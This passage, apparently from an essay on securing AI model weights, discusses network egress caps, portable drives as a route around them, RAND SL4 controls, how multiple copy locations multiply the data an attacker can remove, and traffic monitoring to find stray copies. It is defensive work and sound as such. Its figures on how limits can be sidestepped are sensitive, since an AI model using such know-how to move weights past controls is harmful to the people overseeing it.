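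Portable drives also avoid the network limit, and one that writes 1 GB per second is about 1,300 times as fast as the 30-day cap. If a company limits its network but leaves USB ports working, staff have a reason to use drives instead. RAND deals with portable drives separately at SL4, where companies remove USB ports or fill them with epoxy and ban digital devices near the protected machines.

A company should decide how many copies it needs, and where, before it relies on a cap, because each approved location needs its own boundary and allowance. Ten locations with 67 GB a day each can send out 670 GB a day in total, so an attacker with access to all of them could take 2 TB in three days, instead of the 30 days it would take from one location. With two locations, it would take 15 days. Centralizing storage lowers the total that can leave each day and also reduces the number of large transfers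 that need exceptions.

The company can start measuring its traffic before it has found every copy. A gateway that only counts and reports traffic doesn't interrupt anyone's work, and its records may help find the remaining copies. If 140 GB leaves the cluster for the same office computer every Monday night, there is probably a copy of the model on that computer, and someone can ask its owner.
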